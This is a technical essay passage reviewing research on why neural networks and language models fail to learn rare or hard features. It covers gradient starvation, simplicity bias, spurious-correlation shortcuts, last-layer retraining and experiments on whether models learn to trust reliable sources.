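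The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present at once. It depends mostly on how many features occur together and only weakly on the total number. This is encouraging for rare distinctions, but the loss in this model includes the reconstruction error on all 10,000 features, so training requires the model to learn all of them.

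### Frequency times strength

Rare tasks are the subject of *Why Larger Models Learn More* by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). They start from the usual formula for how a language model's loss falls with its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

With unlimited data the last term goes to zero, but A/N^α remains. If the formula still holds in that limit, a small model can never learn some of what a large one learns. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the curve, so the paper looks for a mechanism that would explain it.

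Its theory concerns a network that learns many linear regression tasks at once. Task k makes up a fraction πₖ of the examples, and its answers depend on several features with strengths sₖ₁, sₖ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. A shared layer of width N compresses the input, and a separate output layer for each task computes the answer from this compressed input. The features of different tasks are at right angles, so learning one task doesn't help with another.

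A feature's utility, πₖsₖⱼ, is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. According to the ranking theorem, the loss is lowest when the shared layer stores the N features with the highest utility, because storing a feature reduces the loss by exactly its utility when the output layers are optimal.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and each has five features, with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 stores the common task's four strongest features and none of the rare task's, even though the rare task's strongest feature is 16 times as strong as the weakest one stored. A network of width 5 also stores the rare task's strongest feature.

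Huang and colleagues checked the ranking by training networks of various widths on 32 tasks for 100,000 steps. The losses matched the prediction closely. In the simplest version, with one feature per task, a network of width 10 learned the ten most common tasks, and networks of other widths followed the same pattern with hardly any deviation. Tasks that didn't fit stayed near the loss of a network that always guesses the average. Training for a million steps made no difference. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone did not.

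### Learning a rare task and then overwriting it

The ranking theorem describes the best final state. During training, a small network learns something about a rare task from each example of it but doesn't retain it. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron and two tasks that require it to point in perpendicular directions. Let θ be the angle between the neuron and the common task's direction. A gradient step of size η on the common task changes θ by −η sin 2θ, and a step on the rare task changes it by +η sin 2θ.

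When θ is small, each common example reduces it by a fraction 2η and each rare example increases it by the same fraction. If η is 0.01 and one example in ten is from the rare task, θ falls by about 17% over nine common examples and rises by 2% on the tenth, so the neuron loses about 15% of its alignment with the rare task every ten examples. A similar model has two neurons, one specialised in each task.

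Wider networks also suffer less interference, because common tasks change the weights only through the part of their answers that the network cannot yet predict. If δ is the size of this unexplained part, weighted by frequency, the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most

2 √(μ₁δ),

where μ₁ is the highest utility of any of their features. If additional width reduces δ to a hundredth, this upper limit falls to a tenth. A rare feature can then displace a common one if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature in the network. Otherwise the common feature eventually takes the dimension back.

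To test retention separately from frequency, the experimenters withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. Longer gaps made learning worse at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

The ranking theorem doesn't predict this effect, since utility depends only on overall frequency. A distinction that matters in occasional bursts may be harder to learn than its utility suggests. The switching between truth and plausibility that Wen and colleagues observed could be the same process, if texts that favour one or the other arrive in clusters.

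### Language models with an invented task

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of an invented task. They assigned each of 100 random tokens a different hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appeared in a row, and the model had to predict one label token if the first number was smaller than the second and another if it was not. In the modular addition task, it had to predict the token whose number was the sum of the two, starting again from 0 after 99. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so the model could not answer those by memorising examples.

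The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at lower frequencies than smaller models did. On modular addition, only the larger models generalised to new pairs, and only when examples were frequent. As in the linear networks, spacing also affected learning, and supplying 100 comparison examples every 100 batches produced a higher loss than supplying one in every batch.

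In a model that had learned the comparison task, the experimenters found a single direction that encoded the hidden order of the tokens. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another example, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time, so the model was using this feature. The feature was harder to recover from the activations when the training examples were rarer or the model was smaller.

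The effect of model size depended on how often comparison examples appeared. With 10 to 100 per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, though larger models needed less data to get there. With one per batch, or about one in 4 million tokens, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off one model after another, while the larger models' loss kept falling. This is good evidence that a small model can fail for reasons other than slow learning, although training lasted only about 50,000 steps and a plateau could end later.

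The measurements of interference are harder to interpret and are weaker evidence than the loss curves. In the 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text had a cosine similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the direction that improved the comparison task, compared with almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text evidently disturbed the relevant weights more in the small model, but the positive similarity means that on average it pushed them in the helpful direction. Random directions are also closer to perpendicular in a larger model, which would bring the similarity closer to zero even if model size had no effect on interference.

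In the invented example of reliable and unreliable posts, the distinction helped with one token in 100,000, which would be about 40 tokens per batch. In that range, model size affected only how fast the comparison task was learned, so rarity would not by itself explain why a small model failed to learn the distinction. However, the comparison task was unusually easy to isolate because it always had the same format and no other cue predicted the answer. Huang and colleagues point out that making a task more frequent may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

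### Features with no utility

More width lets a network learn features of lower utility, but it does not make gradient descent learn features with zero utility. In Huang and colleagues' linear model, once the network has stored every useful feature, the contents of the remaining dimensions don't affect the loss, so those dimensions keep whatever the random starting weights put there.

A wide network can therefore carry traces of a feature that training never rewarded. Suppose the input has 1,024 dimensions, of which 100 are useful, and the shared layer has a width of 200. After training, the layer's 100 spare dimensions cover a random part of the space of the 924 useless ones and capture about 11% of the variance of each on average. A probe might detect such a feature, as Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour from an untrained network. In the sum-of-squares model, by contrast, the loss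 pushes useless features out. The loss doesn't reward developing useless features in either model.

Training on one task may also make a distinction harder to learn later. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) argues that fitting a set of labels can compress differences between inputs that aren't needed to predict those labels. In its experiments with images of handwritten digits, networks trained on a series of tasks became worse at fitting new ones within a fixed number of steps, and the smaller networks declined the most. Limited capacity thus seems to make it harder for a network to learn a distinction it previously ignored, even when limited capacity wasn't why the network ignored it.

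This assumes that features are independent, but the features that matter for safety rarely are. Suppose reliability and good style each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and a linear network has to reproduce both using one dimension. It does best by storing their sum, which accounts for 97.5% of the variance. Their difference, which separates a reliable post written in slang from a well-written but unreliable one, accounts for the other 2.5% and needs a second dimension. Reliability may therefore have high utility on its own, even though the part of it that style does not capture has very little.

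Dependence can also help a feature, because in a network with several layers, a feature that never appears in the output may be a step towards computing one that does. The OLMo models that solved modular addition represented the hidden numbers using periodic waves, although no training example mentioned such waves. A feature therefore has zero utility only if it is useless for both the output and the intermediate steps. The linear model has no intermediate steps. It also has a separate output layer for each task, so it doesn't have to identify the task, whereas a language model does, which adds to what it must learn about a rare task.

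### Why spare neurons may stay unused

The linear model eventually learns any feature with positive utility if it has capacity for it, but nonlinear networks may leave capacity unused. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) analyses how this happens in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that sort inputs into two classes.

Each neuron responds to only some of the examples, and those examples determine a target direction for its weights. With small starting weights, neurons first turn towards their targets and then grow. A neuron's strength grows roughly in proportion to

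exp(c t cos δ),

where t is time, δ is the remaining angle to the target, and c depends on the examples to which the neuron responds. Suppose two neurons have the same target, one with a cosine of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown only a hundredfold. The first then starts to classify their shared examples correctly, which reduces the errors and with them the gradient for both neurons. The second neuron may never catch up.

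Pinson trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on 200 small images to separate aeroplanes and cats from cars and birds. When the starting weights were very small, many neurons ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. Merging these left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. The network had 100 more neurons than it needed for what it learned, so if it had failed to learn some distinction, a shortage of neurons would probably not have been the reason. But merging neurons did affect the loss when the starting weights were an ordinary size, and also when there were 2,000 images, so gradient descent does not always leave this much capacity unused.

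Other work supports parts of this account. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the same two phases of turning and growing, and finds that a neuron's starting orientation determines its final direction. It is uncertain whether this carries over to deep networks. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to that field and its links to deep learning, describes the extension beyond two layers as "widely open". In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) warn against treating a wide network as a collection of smaller ones that learn separately. In Pinson's account, neurons do affect one another through the errors they share.

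Those shared errors explain why spare capacity helps with some distinctions and not others. Once a network has learned its common tasks, their gradient becomes weak and overwrites less of what the network learns about a rare task whose examples it still gets wrong. But if a distinction matters only for examples that the network already gets right, the network gets little gradient for learning it, as *Gradient Starvation* describes, however many neurons are free.

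## What happens when an easier cue predicts the same answer?

Gradient starvation, the loss of learning signal from examples that a network already classifies correctly, follows from the formula for the loss. For tasks with two classes, developers usually use cross-entropy, which is the language model's loss applied to two possible answers. The network outputs a score, positive for one class and negative for the other. Let m be the size of the score, with a plus sign if it favours the right class and a minus sign if it favours the wrong one. The loss on the example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is proportional to

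1 / (1 + eᵐ),

which is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. When the network is guessing, m is 0 and this factor is 0.5. At m = 5 it is 0.007.

### How one feature starves another

An invented classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features. Both predict the class perfectly, but the easy feature x₁ is either 3 or −3, while the hard feature x₂ is either 1 or −1. Each gradient step changes w₁ three times as much as w₂. Since x₁ is also three times as large, the easy feature's contribution to the score grows nine times as fast. If both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.01, the contributions change as follows.

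| Steps | Easy feature | Hard feature | Hard feature if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 4.11 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 100,000 | 8.29 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

After 10,000 steps, the hard feature contributes 0.69, about 15% of what it would contribute without the easy one. Training ten times as long raises its contribution to only 0.92. When the two features disagree on a test example, the 10,000-step classifier follows the easy one with 99.6% confidence. Each feature has its own weight here, so they don't compete for capacity.

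*Gradient Starvation* proves a version of this for very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The proof covers two features of unequal strength that partly occur in the same examples. If they never appeared in the same example, learning the first would not shrink the gradient for the second. The paper also notes that starvation can help when the dominant feature remains reliable after training, because it can keep the network from fitting weaker features that are only noise.

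### Networks that used only the simplest feature

The hard feature in the invented classifier is merely weaker. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied features that are harder to compute. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions. The researchers measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. Each input was a list of numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the class perfectly. One number separated the classes at a single threshold. Along each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

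To see which numbers a trained network relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled a number's values across the test examples. Shuffling the simple number left the network guessing. When they shuffled all the hard numbers, its answers stayed the same and its output scores barely changed. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple number when the input also included 249 hard ones.

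They found the same with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to sort the images perfectly using only the digit, and changing the photograph made no difference. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to sort the photographs alone.

When Shah and colleagues removed the simple number from the lists and trained on as many examples as before, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the hard numbers. So the networks had enough capacity and data in this case.

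The likely explanation is that the hard feature provides almost no gradient early in training. In a feature with three bands, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, so a higher value does not favour either class overall. A network has to combine several units to use this feature, whereas the simple feature needs only one weight. Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent gives the simple feature far larger weights when inputs contain one simple feature, one three-band feature and many irrelevant numbers. The ratio between the weights grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input, and the proof also covers very wide networks.

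Shuffling shows which features a network relies on, but the networks could still have represented the hard features without using them. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with 32-bit inputs. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature that a weighted sum could compute. The other 16 carried a hard feature that required an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. They kept the hard feature matching the label in 90% of examples and varied the easy feature's match rate from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%.

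When the easy feature was nearly useless, the network relied on the hard one. But it already preferred the easy feature when that feature matched the label in only 80% of examples. At that level, a network that uses only the easy feature has a loss of at least 0.72 bits per example on new data, compared with 0.47 bits for one that uses only the hard feature. A probe reliably recovered the hard feature only when the network was using it. More flexible probes did little better, so the distinction was close to absent in this case.

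When two properties of an image each predicted the label perfectly, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Colour was also the easiest to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, so probing a network before training takes little compute and can predict which cue training will favour. The less favoured property was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted every label. Hermann and Lampinen also trained a network to report both the easy and the hard bit feature, and its activations still closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy one alone.

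### Intended features that survive beside a shortcut

Other experiments found the intended feature intact in networks that seemed to ignore it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images and doesn't match in the other 240.

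Researchers usually judge such a network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. This was 73.8% for a network trained on the 95% version and 38.4% for one trained on a version without exceptions. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, both networks scored about 94%, almost as high as a network trained only on birds against grey.

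These networks could recognise the birds, but their last layer, which adds up the features to produce the answer, gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for three other tasks, two of them with the language model BERT.

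| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair in portraits | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

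Average accuracy fell because the averages weight the groups as they occurred in training, where the cue is useful.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with methods that train the whole network to do well on its worst group. On Waterbirds, one such method reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, that method reached 90% and ordinary training reached 91.1%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, the worst-group methods never led by more than one or two percentage points after this retraining. Most of their benefit evidently came from weighting the features differently in the last layer, because ordinary training had represented the intended features about as well.

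*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data. The retrained networks did better on the groups where they performed worst, but they remained susceptible to misleading cues.

### Why the results differ

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Yet a layer retrained on the network's final features could still identify the other half of the image with high accuracy if it showed a second digit or a piece of clothing. This was harder when the other half showed a car or truck, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment. But if the digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of training images,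 the retrained layer identified even the car or truck almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone.

The two-feature classifier shows why 1% of exceptions can make such a difference. If the easy feature matches the label in 99% of examples, its weight stops growing once the classifier predicts from it with 99% confidence, because the matching examples and the exceptions then push that weight equally hard in opposite directions. But both groups push the hard feature's weight in the same direction. Their combined push is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, and stays there until the classifier begins to use the hard feature. If the easy feature always matches the label, the push on the hard feature's weight is about 0.0001 after 100,000 steps and is still falling.

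Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) observed this delay in small networks in *Complexity Matters*. Both the intended feature and the cue were parities (whether the number of −1s in a group of bits is odd or even) or stepped functions that a network can learn piece by piece. Strengthening the cue had little effect on how fast the network learned the intended feature up to a certain strength, but beyond that the delay grew steeply. Even a cue nearly as complex as the intended feature caused a delay. But when the cue matched the label in 99% of examples, the network still eventually learned the intended feature perfectly.

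The network learned the two features in separate groups of neurons, and the neurons for the cue remained after it had learned the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer works mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons for the cue.

Exceptions don't always have this effect. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple number predicted only 95% of the labels and the hard ones predicted all of them, but networks still relied only on the simple one. The networks' accuracy was about 95% on test examples but between 98% and 99.9% on training examples, so they had evidently memorised most of the exceptions. Memorising the exceptions removes the gradient they would otherwise provide. The networks of Qiu and colleagues could not memorise them because they received new examples throughout training. Memorisation may also explain why the easy feature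 prevailed so early for Hermann and Lampinen, who trained on only 256 examples. Their hard feature was also wrong for 10% of the labels, so even a network that had learned it would still have had errors to fit in some other way.

Pretraining also matters. The Waterbirds networks had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that includes many kinds of birds, so they probably had features for recognising birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. That would explain why the network trained without exceptions still recognised birds against a grey background. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected how well the intended features could be recovered. Language models are also pretrained before developers fine-tune them, or train them further on a smaller set of examples. The last-layer results suggest that fine-tuning with a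 shortcut is more likely to leave a distinction learned in pretraining unused than to remove it.

### When more data helps

More data can move a network from a shortcut to the intended feature or away from it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain both effects by treating learning as compression. To send somebody the labels of N examples, we could first describe a rule for predicting them and then correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

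L + N × ℓ,

where L is the length of the rule's description and ℓ is its average loss per example. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total. It switches from an easy rule to a hard one when N exceeds

(L_hard − L_easy) / (ℓ_easy − ℓ_hard).

Suppose the intended rule predicts every label but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut. If the shortcut is right in 75% of examples, describing its errors takes 0.81 bits per example, and the learner switches to the intended rule at about 2,500 examples. If the shortcut is right in 99%, describing its errors takes 0.08 bits per example, and the learner switches at about 25,000. If the shortcut is always right, the learner never switches.

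Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or not. Three quarters of the images came from a source in which low digits were green and high digits red, and the rest came from a source with the colours reversed. Colour alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on many relied on the shape of the digit.

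In a second version of the experiment, more data had the opposite effect. The two sources were equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. The experimenters also flipped 15% of the labels at random before choosing the colours, so shape could predict only 85% of them. Each image included a strip of pixels with one of 50 patterns unique to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which label each colour indicated for that source and predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks relied on shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data and on the patterns when trained on more.

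If memorising the patterns took 3,000 more bits than learning the shapes, an ideal learner would switch from shapes to patterns at about 4,900 examples, because the errors add 0.61 bits per example under the shape rule. More data therefore favours the intended distinction only if nothing else predicts the labels better. When labels contain systematic errors, a complex enough cue may predict those errors, and more data makes that cue worth learning. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can then keep a network using the intended feature.

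The predicted and observed switching points agreed closely across their configurations, with a correlation of 0.976. However, they estimated a rule's description length by training networks on growing samples and adding up the extra loss before the network had learned the rule. A "simple" rule is therefore one that a network learns from few examples, and the theory predicts when a network will switch without explaining why one feature is easier for it to learn than another. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and shifted between features more gradually than an ideal learner would.

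The theory leaves out how long learning takes. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers to compute parities for a fixed number of steps and found that more distinct examples could lower the final accuracy. In one comparison, a wider transformer trained on 30 times as many examples for twice as many steps did worse than a narrower one. Accuracy on the training examples was also low, so the problem was slow learning rather than overfitting. The effect weakened when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data.

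Paren also compared transformers with plain networks without attention layers. The transformers were less affected by noisy labels but had more trouble learning complex features, even when those features were highly predictive and data was plentiful. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. If the difference is real, transformers may be especially prone to rely on an easy cue instead of a more complex feature.

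### Evidence from language models

Easy patterns can also hold back learning in language models. In a transformer, a token's attention weights over earlier tokens add up to 1. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) show that the gradient on an earlier token's attention score is proportional to the share of attention that token already receives. If a punctuation mark's score is 5 higher than that of the token that matters, the token that matters receives less than 1% of the attention, and the gradient on its score is correspondingly small.

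A small transformer trained on artificial computer code had to look up the values of variables. At first it attended to symbols such as the equals sign, and the gradients for variable names stayed small despite large errors. Later these gradients rose sharply, and so did accuracy. Surface patterns helped the network predict other tokens but did not give the values of the variables, so the loss could not fall further without the look-up. Training therefore required the distinction, and the easy patterns only delayed learning it. When an easy cue gives the same answer as the intended distinction, no error remains to make the network learn the distinction.

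Fine-tuning can introduce an easier cue that predicts the same answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a country or a musical genre, had its own grammatical pattern. In the versions that were already instruction-tuned, accuracy was between 92% and 94% when the test used the same patterns. When the test used a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, accuracy fell to 42% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 51% for the 7-billion and 40% for the 13-billion. When the test kept the pattern but replaced words with their opposites, accuracy stayed at 90% or more.

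These drops probably overstate the problem. The sentences were deliberately vague, like "X has an association with Y", so the pattern was often the clearest sign of which fact the sentence was about. It is reasonable for a model to answer with a genre after a genre pattern. The paper also reports results for models as their developers released them. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 dropped from 85% to 48% when the prompt followed an unfamiliar pattern. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, dropped only from 84% to 81%.

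Weaker cues have less consistent effects. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on answers labelled as good or bad. In some versions, the good answers contained an irrelevant cue, such as a date. In others, the good answers covered only a narrow range, such as numbers from 1 to 5. Raising the share of affected data from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy on normal questions, but in several cases accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust, though Shuieh and colleagues call this inconclusive. All of the models were already pretrained and instruction-tuned, so they could answer many of the questions before training on the cue.

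A cue may also affect how a model reaches its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied models trained to solve arithmetic problems in written steps. Certain values in the problems were directly correlated with the solution, and the models skipped steps more often when one of those values appeared.

Accuracy alone may not reveal that a shortcut has replaced the intended feature. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model on questions about videos, first with the video and then with only the text of the question. On one benchmark, the video improved accuracy more after fine-tuning than before, so the model still used the video even if it had also learned a shortcut from the text. On another benchmark, fine-tuning left accuracy with the video unchanged but raised accuracy without it by 17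 percentage points, so the model was relying less on the video for its correct answers.

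## Do language models learn which sources to trust during training?

If every training document starts with its web address, a model can use the address as an easy cue to predict the subject, style and typical mistakes of the text that follows, which lowers the loss. But this doesn't show that the model trusts one site more than another. Trust here concerns how the model later uses a site's claims in contexts that don't mention the source. A model that accurately predicts the text of a hoax site may still answer correctly when asked about the Moon landing, or it may repeat the hoax.

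Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models used an author's name to choose which answer to imitate, but the name was in the input when they answered. It is harder to determine whether a source's record affects how much a model learns from that source's next claim.

### Right and wrong definitions

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this using facts about 4,000 famous people. The researchers gave most of these people a meaningless alias, such as "xyz", and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of short document. A definition linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". A question used only the alias, as in "What did xyz do?", and included the answer, "Queen". Each person had six questions, about gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Definitions and questions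 were always separate documents, so the model never had a definition in its context when answering a question.

Each definition began with a source tag, a random string of six characters. Definitions with one tag were always right, and those with the other were always wrong. For example, a wrong definition might say that the alias "abc" stood for Socrates when all the answers about abc described someone else. The experimenters repeated the training 20 times with new tags, aliases and groups of people, so any difference in how the model treated the tags had to come from the training.

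| Stage | People | Definitions | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Reliable tag, right | Yes |
| 1 | 1,000 | Unreliable tag, wrong | Yes |
| 1 | 400 | None | Yes |
| 1 | 400 | None (real names, no aliases) | Yes |
| 2 | 320 | Reliable tag, right | No |
| 2 | 320 | Unreliable tag, right | No |
| 2 | 320 | New tag, right | No |

The experimenters kept the remaining 240 people out of training for comparison.

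In the second stage of training, every definition was correct, whatever its tag, and there were no questions. Treating the tags differently could not lower the training loss at this stage, but the model did so anyway. Afterwards it answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" and show them in charts without giving figures. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce both equally well, but it made less use of those without the reliable tag when answering questions.

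The gap was wider for direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", which did not appear in training, although accuracy on these was lower overall. The paper calls the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and some training methods do this explicitly by searching for weights from which later training will generalize well. In this experiment, ordinary gradient descent reached such weights.

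In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on questions about people with wrong definitions than on questions about people with no definition. It therefore did not simply reject the unreliable source, even though accepting those definitions made the training questions harder to answer.

### The unfamiliar tag

On the direct questions, the model did better with the third tag, which first appeared in the second stage, than with the reliable tag. This is puzzling because if the model had learned to trust the reliable tag and distrust the unreliable one, its performance with an unfamiliar tag should fall somewhere in between.

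Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result. A model that had only learned to discount the unreliable tag would treat the other two alike. That is closer to what they found, but it doesn't explain the unfamiliar tag's lead. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did learn more from the reliable tag. The two original tags clearly have different effects, but it is less clear that the model had learned to trust the reliable one more than it would trust a new source.

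### When the effect appears

In the main experiment, the tag always indicated correctly whether a definition was right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less accurate tags, down to tags that were right half the time. At that level, the tag had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions more when they agreed with the answers. The tag mattered more as its accuracy rose. When it was correct for 95% of the people, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on five answers about each of these people. The tag had become a shortcut, since using it is easier than checking a definition against answers in other documents.

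Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. But the task requires background knowledge, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK, which smaller models may lack. So we can't infer that they lacked the capacity to distinguish the tags.

A much smaller transformer, with 70 million parameters and no pretraining, showed the effect on a task that needed no such knowledge. Aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight numbers. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs, and it depended on having few training questions. With more than the original 12 per alias, accuracy could reach 99%, but correct definitions then made no difference because the model could work out each number from the answers.

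The effect also appeared in Llama 2, in the larger GPT-Neo models and in an image network trained on grids of handwritten digits. It was less consistent in T5, a transformer with a different design. When trained in two stages, T5 showed the effect on the questions about people but not on similar questions about films and books.

Word order may limit how far the effect carries over to ordinary text. The effect appeared on direct questions only when the name came at the end of the definition. This fits an earlier finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

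### Why a definition with one tag teaches more

A training step on a definition can also change the model's answers to questions. If L_d is the loss on the definition, L_q the loss on a question about the same person and η the step size, a small step on the definition changes L_q by approximately

−η ∇L_d · ∇L_q,

where ∇ denotes the gradient. The definition teaches the answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, and it teaches more if they are longer.

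Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions and questions were better aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. They also appeared to be larger, which would increase the effect. The first stage had apparently changed the weights so that training on a definition with the reliable tag would change more answers than training on one with the unreliable tag.

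This doesn't explain why training produced such weights. The paper's hypothesis relies on each gradient step using only a batch of examples. According to earlier theory, training on small batches favours weights that give different examples similar gradients, and this tendency weakens as batches get larger. In the first stage, aligning the gradients would do less harm for correct definitions than for wrong ones, so the alignment might develop mainly for the reliable tag.

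The experiments only partly support this. The effect shrank with larger batches and nearly disappeared when a batch contained almost all the data, but accuracy fell on every kind of question, so the model may have learned less overall. Also, the theory is about variance, which depends on the distance between gradients, and for the new definitions that distance was no smaller with the reliable tag and may have been larger. There is good evidence that the gradients were aligned, but little evidence that batch size is the reason.

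The model might instead store definitions from both sources and retrieve the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the experimenters trained linear probes on the activations the model produced while processing a question. The probes could not detect which tag the alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had been defined. They succeeded only when the alias came before the tag in the definitions.

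In the standard version, the tag affected how much the model learned from a definition but apparently left no record of the source that could be linearly decoded. Someone looking for a "reliable source" feature as the model answered would probably have missed a difference that showed in its behaviour.

### Stored knowledge and junk text

Pretraining involves far more facts than these experiments, and a model can't memorise all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training it on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The attributes came from fixed lists, so we can calculate how much information they contain, which is about 47 bits per person. The accuracy of a trained model's predictions gives a lower bound on how many bits it has stored.

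Models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as before, or about 0.05 bits per parameter. Putting a special token in front of every useful text increased this tenfold, to half of the original amount, even though the models had no advance information about what the token meant.

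Longer training also helped. With junk and no token, the models stored a third of the original amount after 300 exposures to each fact, two thirds after 600 and about three quarters after 1,000. By then they stored about 15 times as much useful knowledge per parameter as they had after 100 exposures to the same mixture, so a lack of room is unlikely to be the main reason for the initial loss. The junk may have kept overwriting what the models had learned, as common tasks did to rare ones in the narrow networks of Huang and colleagues.

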